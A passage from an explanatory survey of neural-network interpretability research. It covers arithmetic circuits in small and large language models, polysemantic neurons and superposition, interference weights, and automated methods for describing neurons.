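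Yip and colleagues found that the sum over real neurons differs from the integral by only 3% to 5%. But the formula explained 86% of the variance in the network's complete scores, while the same formula without the awkward factor explained 98%. The derivation was right about most of what the layer does, and they traced the discrepancy to a weaker wave it had left out, which appears in each neuron's input at twice the main frequency. This wave adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)), which favours the right answer most strongly where the main term is weakest.

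They also trained 150 more networks from different random starting points. In 100 of the 151, the main input and output frequencies matched for every neuron, excluding neurons dominated by a constant. Of those 100, 78 followed the doubled-phase rule closely at all their main frequencies. Another 27 networks had mismatched frequencies in fewer than ten neurons. So the explanation fits most of the networks fairly well, but only about half pass both checks in full, even though all 151 had the same design and task.

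### Arithmetic in a full-size model

Language models can also add, although nobody trained them only to do that. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four of them do arithmetic, focusing mainly on Llama3-8B. The prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", covered all four basic operations and used numbers up to 300. Each answer had to be a single token, so the model could not write out intermediate steps.

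They found the parts involved by swapping in activations from another problem, such as 21 + 17, one component at a time, and keeping the components whose swap most changed the probabilities of the two problems' answers. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needs twenty. From layer 16 of 32 onwards, MLP layers at the final position produce the answer.

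Nikankin and colleagues then set everything outside this circuit to its average and measured how much of the right answer's logit remained. This measure, called faithfulness, averaged 0.96, where the full model scores 1. But it compares the right answer's logit with the highest logit, so a circuit can score close to 1 even if it gives a wrong answer a slightly higher logit.

Within those later MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for high faithfulness. That is some 1.5% of each layer and 3,200 neurons for each operation. Many of them follow rules that a person can recognise:

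- A neuron in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of those results.
- A neuron in layer 30 fires when the two numbers in a subtraction are equal, and raises the score of 0.
- A neuron in layer 17 fires when either number in an addition leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 5. It doesn't promote any obvious answer, and probably supplies later layers with information.

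Nikankin and colleagues call such rules heuristics, and the whole method a "bag of heuristics". The rules can solve 226 − 68 only in combination. Suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts results ending in 8, and a third boosts results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. The only result that all three boost is 158.

They inspected activation patterns by eye to define the types of rule, then wrote a program to sort the neurons. If a rule covers 1,000 problems, the program takes the 1,000 problems on which the neuron is most active, or on which it most helps the right answer, and checks how many of them the rule covers. An overlap of at least 60% counts as a match. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons follow at least one rule. The standard is loose because up to 40% of a neuron's strongest cases can fall outside its rule, and the program tries many rules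 on each neuron.

The ablations are more convincing. Setting all the neurons for one rule to zero cut accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems. Nikankin and colleagues also removed only the neurons whose rules apply to a particular problem, which hurt performance far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules don't apply.

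The account is much worse at predicting mistakes. On average, more neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to the ones it got right, but they gave the right answer slightly less total support. This is not the pattern one would expect if the model failed where too few rules applied. A finished explanation should let a reader predict which sums the model will get wrong, but the list of rules alone doesn't, because the difference in support only shows up when the neurons' actual activations are added up.

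### Is there an algorithm behind the heuristics?

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the residual stream represents a number partly as a position along a line and partly as angles on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, a shape they call a helix. On their account, attention heads in GPT-J copy the helices for a and b to the final position, MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later layers use that helix to produce the answer. This is essentially Nanda and colleagues' algorithm, with periods suited to decimal numbers.

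They tested the helix by corrupting the first number in GPT-J's prompt and then restoring only what the helix captures. This raised the right answer's logit by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 for restoring the whole residual stream at that position and 6.13 for restoring a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions as the helix. The helix did worse than that summary on multiplying by 1.5, dividing by 5 and solving a simple equation, so it can't fully explain the model's arithmetic.

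The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that takes its input from the period-5 circle would naturally fire on numbers with a particular remainder when divided by 5, which is one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics. The neurons in the modular-addition network would probably also look like a bag of heuristics if examined one at a time, because each fires for some sums and promotes a set of answers, many of them wrong. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) similarly suggests, from a small study of Llama 3 8B, that heuristic neurons may be fragments of circuits that handle the units, tens and hundreds separately.

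But we can't yet conclude that there is a clean algorithm after all. Yip and colleagues needed a whole paper to explain how a network with 512 neurons turns two helices into one. The studies also test GPT-J on different additions. It gets 80.5% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's right but only 23% of Nikankin and colleagues', so a good explanation of how it handles the easier set might not extend to the harder one.

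More recent work supports the importance of the heuristic neurons. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a small set of neurons that matter in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The neurons clearly carry the answer in every format. But the copied activations came from a run that had already worked out the answer, so the correction reveals little about how the model computes it.

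One way to make progress is to test rival accounts against each other. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) does this for a different task. It derives candidate procedures, including the correct rule, from the task itself before looking for them in the model, then measures which one best predicts the model's answers and its response to interventions. Nikankin and colleagues started from the neurons and named the patterns they saw, which makes it easier to miss a procedure that no single neuron displays.

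### The work that people did

| | Car neuron | Addition modulo 113 | Arithmetic in Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour explained | When one neuron fires | All of the network's scores | Answers to two-number problems |
| Share explained | Not measured | 95% of the variance in scores | Faithfulness of 0.96 for the circuit; 91% of its top neurons match a rule |
| Inputs covered | Photographs, with no stated limits | All 12,769 pairs | Numbers up to 300, on problems the model gets right |
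| Human effort | Part of "thousands of hours" studying neurons | "Significant amounts of manual effort" | People chose the rule types, a program sorted the neurons |

The percentages are not comparable. The 95% for modular addition measures how well an explicit formula reproduces the network's output. The 0.96 for Llama3-8B only indicates that the researchers kept enough of the model, and it would be just as high if nobody knew what the neurons did.

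Programs already did much of the measuring in these studies, and a program can repeat an ablation on thousands of neurons. But people supplied the ideas. Someone had to recognise a wheel, notice that the activations in a small transformer were periodic, or decide to look for rules such as "result between 150 and 180". Nikankin and colleagues list their reliance on such human categories as a limitation. Yip and colleagues call their own approach "highly labour intensive" and think it needs automated tools to be of practical use.

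An automated system would therefore have to invent the vocabulary as well as apply it. It would also have to work out how neurons combine, since accurate descriptions of the five toy neurons would not reveal that they add. Finally, it would have to notice when a good explanation is incomplete, as Yip and colleagues did when a formula they had correctly derived fitted the network's scores worse than a simpler one.

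## Why do neurons in well-trained networks seem to respond to unrelated things?

Every explanation so far depended on somebody recognising what individual neurons respond to, such as wheels or subtractions with two equal numbers, but for many neurons nobody could. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the problem to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues on neurons that fire for many types of feature. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In 2017, Olah and colleagues showed one that responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies, and suggested that neurons may not be the right units for understanding networks.

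### The evidence from language models

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer with one block and 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the neurons' activations, and co-author Adam Jermyn rated neurons and SAE features without knowing which were which.

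Earlier ratings focused on the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, and in those texts a polysemantic neuron can seem to have one meaning. So Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into eleven equal intervals and took examples from all of them. Jermyn scored each interval on how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and whether it fitted both the texts that activated the unit and the tokens it promoted. Out of 14 points, the median neuron got 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it, and the median feature interval got 12.

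They also found SAE features with no matching neuron. One fired on Hebrew, but none of the 512 neurons had the main Hebrew characters among the examples that activated it most strongly. Another fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The neuron that best matched it also fired on program code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

These ratings are weaker evidence than the gap between 0 and 12 suggests. One person scored 412 intervals from 162 units, and the model was very small, with only 512 neurons to handle every kind of text. In a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons, Korean and citations might not have to share a neuron. But OpenAI's automatically written descriptions of neurons in a larger model also scored poorly in 2023, so the problem looked general.

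Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) got a more mixed result in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which studied seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose over 100 features in advance, such as whether a text is in French or is Python code, and trained probes to detect each feature using at most k neurons in a layer. Setting k = 1 tests whether one neuron is enough to detect the feature.

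Each probe's score, called F1, combines its precision (the share of its detections that are right) with its recall (the share of real cases it detects). Suppose a neuron fires on every French text and on an equal number of German ones. As a detector of French, it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. We can't tell from this score alone whether the neuron is polysemantic or represents something broader than French.

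In the early layers, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that each fired on a large collection of unrelated words and phrases. The model represented a phrase like "social security" by combining several such neurons. In the middle layers, single neurons seemed dedicated to broader properties, such as whether the text is Python code. But the results of a probe depend on the texts used. If they contain only politicians' names and random words, a neuron for people in general will look like a neuron for politicians. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that nobody yet had a method for proving that a neuron has just one meaning.

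Some neurons recur across models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) correlated neurons' activations over 100 million tokens across five GPT-2 models trained from different random initial weights. Between 1% and 5% of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs as a neuron in another model, and these usually had clear interpretations. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that such neurons appear early in training, that over 80% of them remain universal at later stages, and that ablating them significantly raises the loss. The remaining neurons may also be interpretable, since one model may give a feature its own neuron while another spreads it over several, and this comparison would then find no match.

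Some apparent mixing may also come from how researchers measure it. A neuron that fires on both "river bank" and "financial bank" counts as polysemantic by standard measures, but it may just respond to the word "bank" before the model has distinguished the two meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that shared word forms explain most of what these measures detect, and superposition only a small remainder.

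### Storing five features in two numbers

Superposition is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons. A space with n dimensions can fit only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions if their directions can overlap slightly.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in a network that has to compress a list of features x into fewer numbers and then recover it:

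h = Wx, and x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each direction to estimate each feature. The constants b adjust the estimates, and ReLU sets negative ones to zero. Each feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

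How the network stores five features in two dimensions depends on their sparsity, or how often each feature is absent. When all the features are always present, the network stores the two most important ones in a dimension each and doesn't store the rest. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five in a pentagon.

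Elhage and colleagues explain this as a trade between the benefit of storing a feature and the interference it causes. Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the right-hand sum runs over pairs of different features. The left-hand sum falls as the network stores more features fully, and the right-hand sum rises as their directions overlap. In this linear network, storing more features than there are dimensions never pays. With the ReLU, an overlap costs nothing if it is negative and only one feature is present, because the false signal it produces is negative and gets removed. A negative b extends this to small positive overlaps.

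A smaller case shows why sparsity matters so much. Suppose the network can store only one number for two equally important features, x₁ and x₂, each present with probability p. It could store x₁ and always guess the average for x₂, which gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it could store h = x₁ − x₂, reading a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. This causes errors only when both features are present, and the expected squared error is p²/3. If both are always present, sharing the number gives four times the error of ignoring x₂ (0.333 against 0.083). If each is present a tenth of the time, sharing gives about a ninth of the error (0.0033 against 0.031).

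In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1, neighbours overlap by cos 72°, or 0.309, and the other pairs by cos 144°, or −0.809. When only feature 1 is present, with value 1, WᵀWx is (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309). ReLU removes the two negative entries, and setting every entry of b to −0.309 removes the two false signals of 0.309. The bias also lowers the estimate for feature 1 to 0.69, which the network can partly correct by lengthening its directions.

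But the network still fails on some combinations. If features 1 and 3 both have value 1, they largely cancel, and each gets an estimate of only 0.191. Feature 2 lies between them and gets 0.618. After subtracting 0.309, the network outputs a positive value for feature 2, which is absent, and misses both features that are present. At 90% sparsity, however, two or more of the five features occur together in only about 8% of inputs.

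Now suppose the features are Korean text, citations, dialogue, DNA sequences and Python code. Each contributes the following to the two stored numbers:

| Feature | Direction | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean text | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Citations | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Dialogue | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| DNA sequences | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Python code | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

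The first number rises strongly for Korean, rises weakly for citations and Python code, and falls for dialogue and DNA. Viewed alone, it looks much like the polysemantic neuron that Bricken and colleagues described, even though every feature has its own clear direction.

The toy model shows how features can be stored, but not how neurons compute with them. Its two stored numbers don't pass through an activation function, so they have no privileged basis, meaning the pentagon could sit at any angle. If it were turned by 18 degrees, the first number would not respond to citations at all. Real neurons have an activation function. Elhage and colleagues think this pushes features towards single neurons, while superposition pushes them away. They also trained a small network that computes absolute values in superposition, but thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.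 Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about whether the neurons of large language models are in superposition.

### Other ways to get a mixed neuron

A neuron's responses to unrelated things don't prove superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) requires evidence that the features' directions are not perpendicular and that one can recover more features than there are dimensions. A collection of neuron descriptions establishes neither, and a neuron can look polysemantic for at least four other reasons.

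One reason is that training rewards accurate predictions, whether or not the neurons are readable. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example in which a model has a single neuron that either fires or doesn't, and each text contains exactly one of four features, A, B, C and D, which determines the next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but its loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. This example still depends on a shortage of neurons, since with one neuron per feature the model would never have to guess.

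Chance can produce polysemantic neurons even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. Before training, a neuron's random weights may happen to match both dogs and aeroplanes slightly better than any other neuron's do. Training strengthens these existing matches, so the neuron can end up representing both.

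*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, calculates how often this should happen in a network much like the toy model above, with an added penalty that pushes each feature onto a single neuron. With n features and m neurons, any two features start out best matched to the same neuron with probability 1/m. In half of these cases the weights have opposite signs, so the network can use positive activations for one feature and negative ones for the other. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/4m. With 256 features, that is 64 polysemantic neurons in a network of 256 neurons, or 4 in a network of 4,096. Experiments with networks in this range agreed with the formula.

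Enlarging the network enough to get rid of these neurons would take roughly n² neurons for n features, or about 65,000 for 256 features. The report suggests a less demanding remedy: duplicate a polysemantic neuron, halve the output weights of both copies, add a little noise and continue training, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. But two features never occur together in the report's training data. A commenter predicted that polysemanticity would drop sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. One of the researchers agreed that the result is sensitive to this assumption but thought it fairly realistic, since most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. Nobody knows how much of the polysemanticity in large models arises this way.

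The things a neuron responds to may also be related in a way that the observer doesn't recognise. The neuron in Llama3-8B that fires on numbers with a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 would look polysemantic to anyone who saw it fire on 7, 132 and 212 and didn't think of remainders. Elhage and colleagues avoid defining features as properties that humans understand, because a model such as AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might learn a chemical structure for which people have no concept yet. This explanation is hard to rule out for any particular neuron, but also too easy to invoke. Supporting it requires finding the category and using it to predict new inputs on which the neuron fires.

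Finally, neurons can share a computation even when there are plenty of them. In the network that adds modulo 113, 433 neurons serve only five frequencies. Each neuron fires on many sums that have nothing obvious in common, because it performs only a small part of a large group's computation.

These causes call for different remedies. If there are more features than neurons, a sparse autoencoder can help, and a larger network might too. Further training might separate neurons that merged by chance. If the observer lacks the right concept, a better description of the neuron may be enough.

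### Does better performance make neurons harder to read?

Larger networks have more neurons, which might make them more readable. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They used nine image models with 7 million to 89 million parameters, some trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The units they tested were mostly neurons of convolutional networks.

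Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images activated it more. With real photographs as examples, they chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. They did slightly worse on the newest models than on the oldest, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), which is the network that contains the car neuron.

The 80% came from an easy test, because the two new images had the most extreme activations in the whole collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the models with images from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the top, accuracy dropped sharply. People had learned to recognise what activates a unit most, but not how it behaves in general.

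Testing every unit this way would be too expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that compares images for similarity. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.98 for whole models and 0.80 for single units. They ran it on over 70 million units in 835 vision models. More accurate models tended to have less readable units, and readability also tended to fall as accuracy rose during training. GoogLeNet had the most readable units, but the differences between models were modest, with average scores from 0.80 to 0.91.

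Both studies used a test that people can partly pass without understanding the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues repeated the 2023 test but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about what the unit responds to. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one model and 53.6% on another, presumably by ruling out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples. Subtracting these baselines reverses the two models' ranking.

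Colin and colleagues therefore had participants click on the part of a new image where they expected a feature to fire, or describe the feature in their own words, so that there was no wrong option to rule out. Among the six vision transformers tested, the four general-purpose "foundation" models had less readable features than a model of similar size trained on labelled images. For clicking, where 50 is chance, that model scored 86 and the others between 71 and 80. DINOv2 had the lowest clicking score, yet participants were most confident in their descriptions of its features, so confidence is a poor guide to how well people understand a feature.

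They conclude that readability is unrelated to performance, but six models are too few to establish this. The correlations between readability and performance at recognising and outlining objects were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, and the study could easily have missed a real trade-off with so small a sample. How concentrated a feature's activity was in one part of the image did predict readability. The study also tested SAE features from each model's last layers, not neurons, so it can't show whether neurons have become less readable.

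For language models, the evidence points somewhat the other way. Gurnee and colleagues' probing study found that larger models used fewer neurons to represent a feature, on average. Some features gained a dedicated neuron as models grew, others split into finer ones, and many stayed the same or changed without a clear pattern. Models that perform better can apparently still have readable neurons, though better performance doesn't reliably produce them.

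### When the units are readable but the connections are not

Another problem is that even perfectly readable neurons can have connections that serve no purpose, because neurons in different layers affect each other through a shared residual stream. In Qwen3-8B, over 440,000 neurons share a stream of about 4,000 numbers, so their input and output vectors can't all be perpendicular. Any overlap between one neuron's output vector and another's input vector connects the two. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies such connections in toy models.

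Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a real but very small transformer trained on English text and code. It has one block, 2.9 million parameters, 1,024 neurons and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Given "ACETYLCHOLIN", which ends in the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But through its direct path to the output, "IN" most strongly promotes "utions", which never follows it in the training data. This connection can only make predictions worse. It presumably exists because 4,096 tokens have to share 256 dimensions.

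To study all such connections, they replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the layer's output from its input. They then calculated the direct connection between every pair of units, where a unit is a token, a position in the text, a transcoder feature or an output score. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million "virtual weights", which they scored in two ways:

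- Effectiveness estimates how much removing the weight would change the model's predicted probabilities.
- Helpfulness is how much the loss rises, on average, when one removes the weight. A harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

A large weight can be ineffective. If a weight raises one token's score by a, and that token has probability p, the effectiveness on that text is about ½a²p(1 − p). Raising the score of a one-in-a-million token by 2 gives an effectiveness of 0.000002, while raising the score of a token with probability 0.3 by only 0.5 gives 0.026. "utions" is also very unlikely, because other parts of the model lower its score whenever "IN" appears. Sorting the connections from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size moved "E" up to second place and left plausible upper-case endings at the top.

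The size of a feature's inputs can also be a misleading guide to their importance. One feature fires on line breaks in program code, but its largest positive inputs are signals about position in the text. Other position signals, arriving through attention, nearly cancel them. The most important inputs are negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which stop the feature from firing on those tokens.

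Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70% of virtual weights while raising the loss by only 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. But the remaining model was still unreadable. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Keeping only the weights whose helpfulness was statistically significant would still leave tens of millions to explain in a model with one block. They estimate that keeping 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights, more than the original model has parameters.

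They suspect that better units would give a sparser set of connections. Their transcoder still contains several polysemantic features, and grouping tokens by language or part of speech might replace thousands of connections with a few. But the connection from "IN" to "utions" doesn't depend on the transcoder, because it runs between two tokens whose meanings nobody disputes. It is therefore good evidence that superposition in the residual stream creates useless connections in a trained model, though not that the neurons themselves are in superposition.

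Such connections are one reason researchers often explain a single answer at a time. Only some units are active on a given text, so most of the useless connections drop out. Olah and colleagues write that avoiding these interference weights was their main reason for studying models this way, though the resulting explanations cover only one prompt, not the whole network.

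## How can a program write a description of a neuron?

Explaining one answer at a time leaves fewer neurons to consider, but someone still has to find out what each one does. For *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had an expert describe 100 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, taking about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that rate, one person would need about 27,500 hours to describe them all, or some 14 years of full-time work.

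Researchers have therefore written programs that produce a description, a short text saying when a neuron fires or what it contributes.

### Labels and captions for vision neurons

The earliest of these programs worked on image classifiers. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues used photographs in which people had outlined and labelled objects, parts, materials and colours. Their program marks the areas of each photograph where a neuron is most active and compares them with the outlined areas for each label. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if a neuron is active on 100 pixels, lamps cover 80, and 60 pixels belong to both, the score for "lamp" is 60/120, or 0.5. The neuron gets the label with the highest score, so the program can only find things that people have already labelled.

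MILAN (2022), by Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, writes a caption instead of choosing from a list. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, MILAN looks for the caption with the highest pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more probable the caption is for the active areas than in general. The most probable caption for these areas would often be vague, such as "animals". Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.2 for these areas and 0.1 overall, while "dog ears" has 0.05 and 0.001. The areas make "animals" twice as probable but "dog ears" fifty times as probable, so MILAN would choose "dog ears".

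### GPT-4 describes the neurons of GPT-2

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI applied this idea to text. They described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in four steps:

1. They ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 and recorded every neuron's activation on every token.
2. They gave GPT-4, the explainer model, the five excerpts on which a neuron was most active, listing each token with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4 wrote a short description.
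3. They gave a language model acting as a simulator the description and some other excerpts, without the activations. For each token, it assigned a probability to each number from 0 to 10, and the average weighted by these probabilities was its prediction.
4. They scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

Suppose a neuron responds to plural nouns, and more strongly to those that refer to people. The table compares its activations on six tokens with predictions a simulator might make from three descriptions.

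| Token | Actual | "Plural nouns" | "Nouns and verbs" | "Words for occupations" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| secretaries | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| near | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cars | 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| have | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Score | | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

For the description "plural nouns", the actual activations average 2 and the predictions average 3. We subtract each average from its own set of values, then multiply the two differences for each token. The products add up to 72. The squared differences add up to 56 for the activations and 108 for the predictions, so the correlation is 72/√(56 × 108), or 0.93.

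"Nouns and verbs" scores worse because it is too broad and wrongly predicts a high activation on "have". "Words for occupations" misses "cars" but still scores 0.88, because the largest activation affects the score most. A description can therefore score well even if it covers only the strongest part of a neuron's behaviour. Correlation also ignores scale, so halving every prediction would leave all three scores unchanged.

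Most of the real scores were far lower. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 descriptions, about one neuron in 300, scored at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting. The average score was 0.151, and scores fell in later layers. A correlation of 0.15 means the predictions account for about 2% of the variance in a neuron's activation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) later tested 400 of the neurons and found a similar average of 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator.

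Human writers did better than GPT-4, but their descriptions also scored poorly, according to the summary in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). So GPT-4's limitations as a writer only partly explain its low scores. Some neurons may have no accurate short description, and the simulator may use even an accurate description poorly. Atkinson and Feucht note that simulators improved with size but remained worse than people at predicting activations.

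Bills and colleagues were able to raise the scores somewhat. They had GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples to its own description, then revise the description based on how the neuron responded. Descriptions also improved slowly as the explainer model got larger. But scores dropped sharply when the model being explained was larger. OpenAI suggested this might be because later layers are harder to explain.

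Bills and colleagues achieved a much larger gain by describing directions in a layer's activations instead of individual neurons. They started with a random direction, wrote a description of it, adjusted the direction to fit the simulator's predictions better, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. Describable directions therefore exist, but because the search selected them for being describable, their scores are not evidence that GPT-2 uses them.

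Bills and colleagues also proposed a stricter score, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much GPT-2's next-token probabilities change. It then compares this change with the one caused by setting the neuron to its average:

score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activation)

If the simulated activations change the probabilities by 0.02 and the average changes them by 0.05, the score is 0.6. This score gives more weight to errors that affect the model's output, but it takes a lot of compute, so the paper mostly uses correlation.

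### Choosing among many candidates

GPT-4 wrote one description per neuron, and a single attempt can easily miss the pattern. Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, had a model write many descriptions of each neuron and kept the highest-scoring one. For one neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, four of five candidates mentioned things like technical terms or capital letters and scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

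To get varied candidate descriptions, they changed which examples the explainer model saw and how many. They also marked the tokens on which the neuron fired instead of listing a number beside every token, because the numbers had broken up the text and made it harder to read. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered the scores, perhaps because the candidates became more alike.

Scoring that many candidates with a large simulator would have taken too much compute, so Choi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict activations directly from a description and a text. They also trained the explainer model, GPT-4o-mini, on the best of 50 candidates for each of 2,000 neurons. The trained explainer needed 50 attempts to reach a score that would have taken the untrained one about 150. For each final description, they chose the best of 25 candidates.

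Llama's gated neurons can have negative activations, so each neuron got two descriptions, one for its most positive activations and one for its most negative. One neuron's most positive examples included "Eastern" Sierra and the "east coast", while its most negative ones came from the Pacific Northwest. The positive examples still mix cases where both of the neuron's inputs are positive with cases where both are negative.

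On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human expert's 0.55. The automatic description won for 75 of the 100. The comparison favoured the program in two ways:

- The program chose from 25 candidates, while the expert, who could also see the scores and revise, tried about three.
- The simulator had learned from descriptions written by a similar program. With an untrained simulator, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, although the program still won for 65 neurons.

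The rise from 0.151 to 0.61 also doesn't establish a fourfold improvement, because Choi and colleagues studied a different model and tested each description on 20 excerpts that strongly activated the neuron and only five random ones. They warn that their descriptions may not fit a neuron's weaker activations, and that neurons that strongly influence an answer often have activations outside the top range.

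The low cost is less open to dispute. Describing every neuron in the model cost about $21,100, or $0.046 per neuron, including both signs, all the candidates and their scoring. The research group EleutherAI put the cost of describing 1.5 million SAE features at $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. This lowers the cost per feature from about 13 cents to less than a cent.

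Paying people to check the descriptions costs far more than writing them. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) budgets about $2.20 for three crowd workers to test one description of one neuron. At that price, checking both descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would cost about $2 million, nearly a hundred times what it cost to write them.

### Describing what a neuron contributes

All the methods so far describe the texts on which a neuron fires, but not what effect its firing has. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It could be making a capital letter more likely or adding one to a count of sentences, and the description "fires on full stops" fits both. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-2 descriptions and found that even the most confident ones had "little to no causal efficacy".

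In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe the other half, using two methods:

- VocabProj takes the dot product of the neuron's output vector with the vector for each token in the vocabulary, after normalising the output vector. The highest and lowest results are the tokens whose scores the neuron directly raises or lowers most.
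- TokenChange fixes the neuron's activation at a high value while the model reads 32 random prompts, and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

An explainer model then turns the list of tokens into a description. The standard method, called MaxAct, gives this model the texts that activate the neuron most.

The two kinds of description can complement each other. One SAE feature in the open model Gemma-2 2B fires on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and its output favours "week", "day" and "year". The feature seems to detect an event and promote words for its time, as in "election year", but neither list alone would suggest this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions for 100 SAE features and judged the two similar for 41% of them. For 23%, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. For another 23%, the VocabProj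 description was a more general version of the MaxAct one, and for 13% the two had no clear relation.

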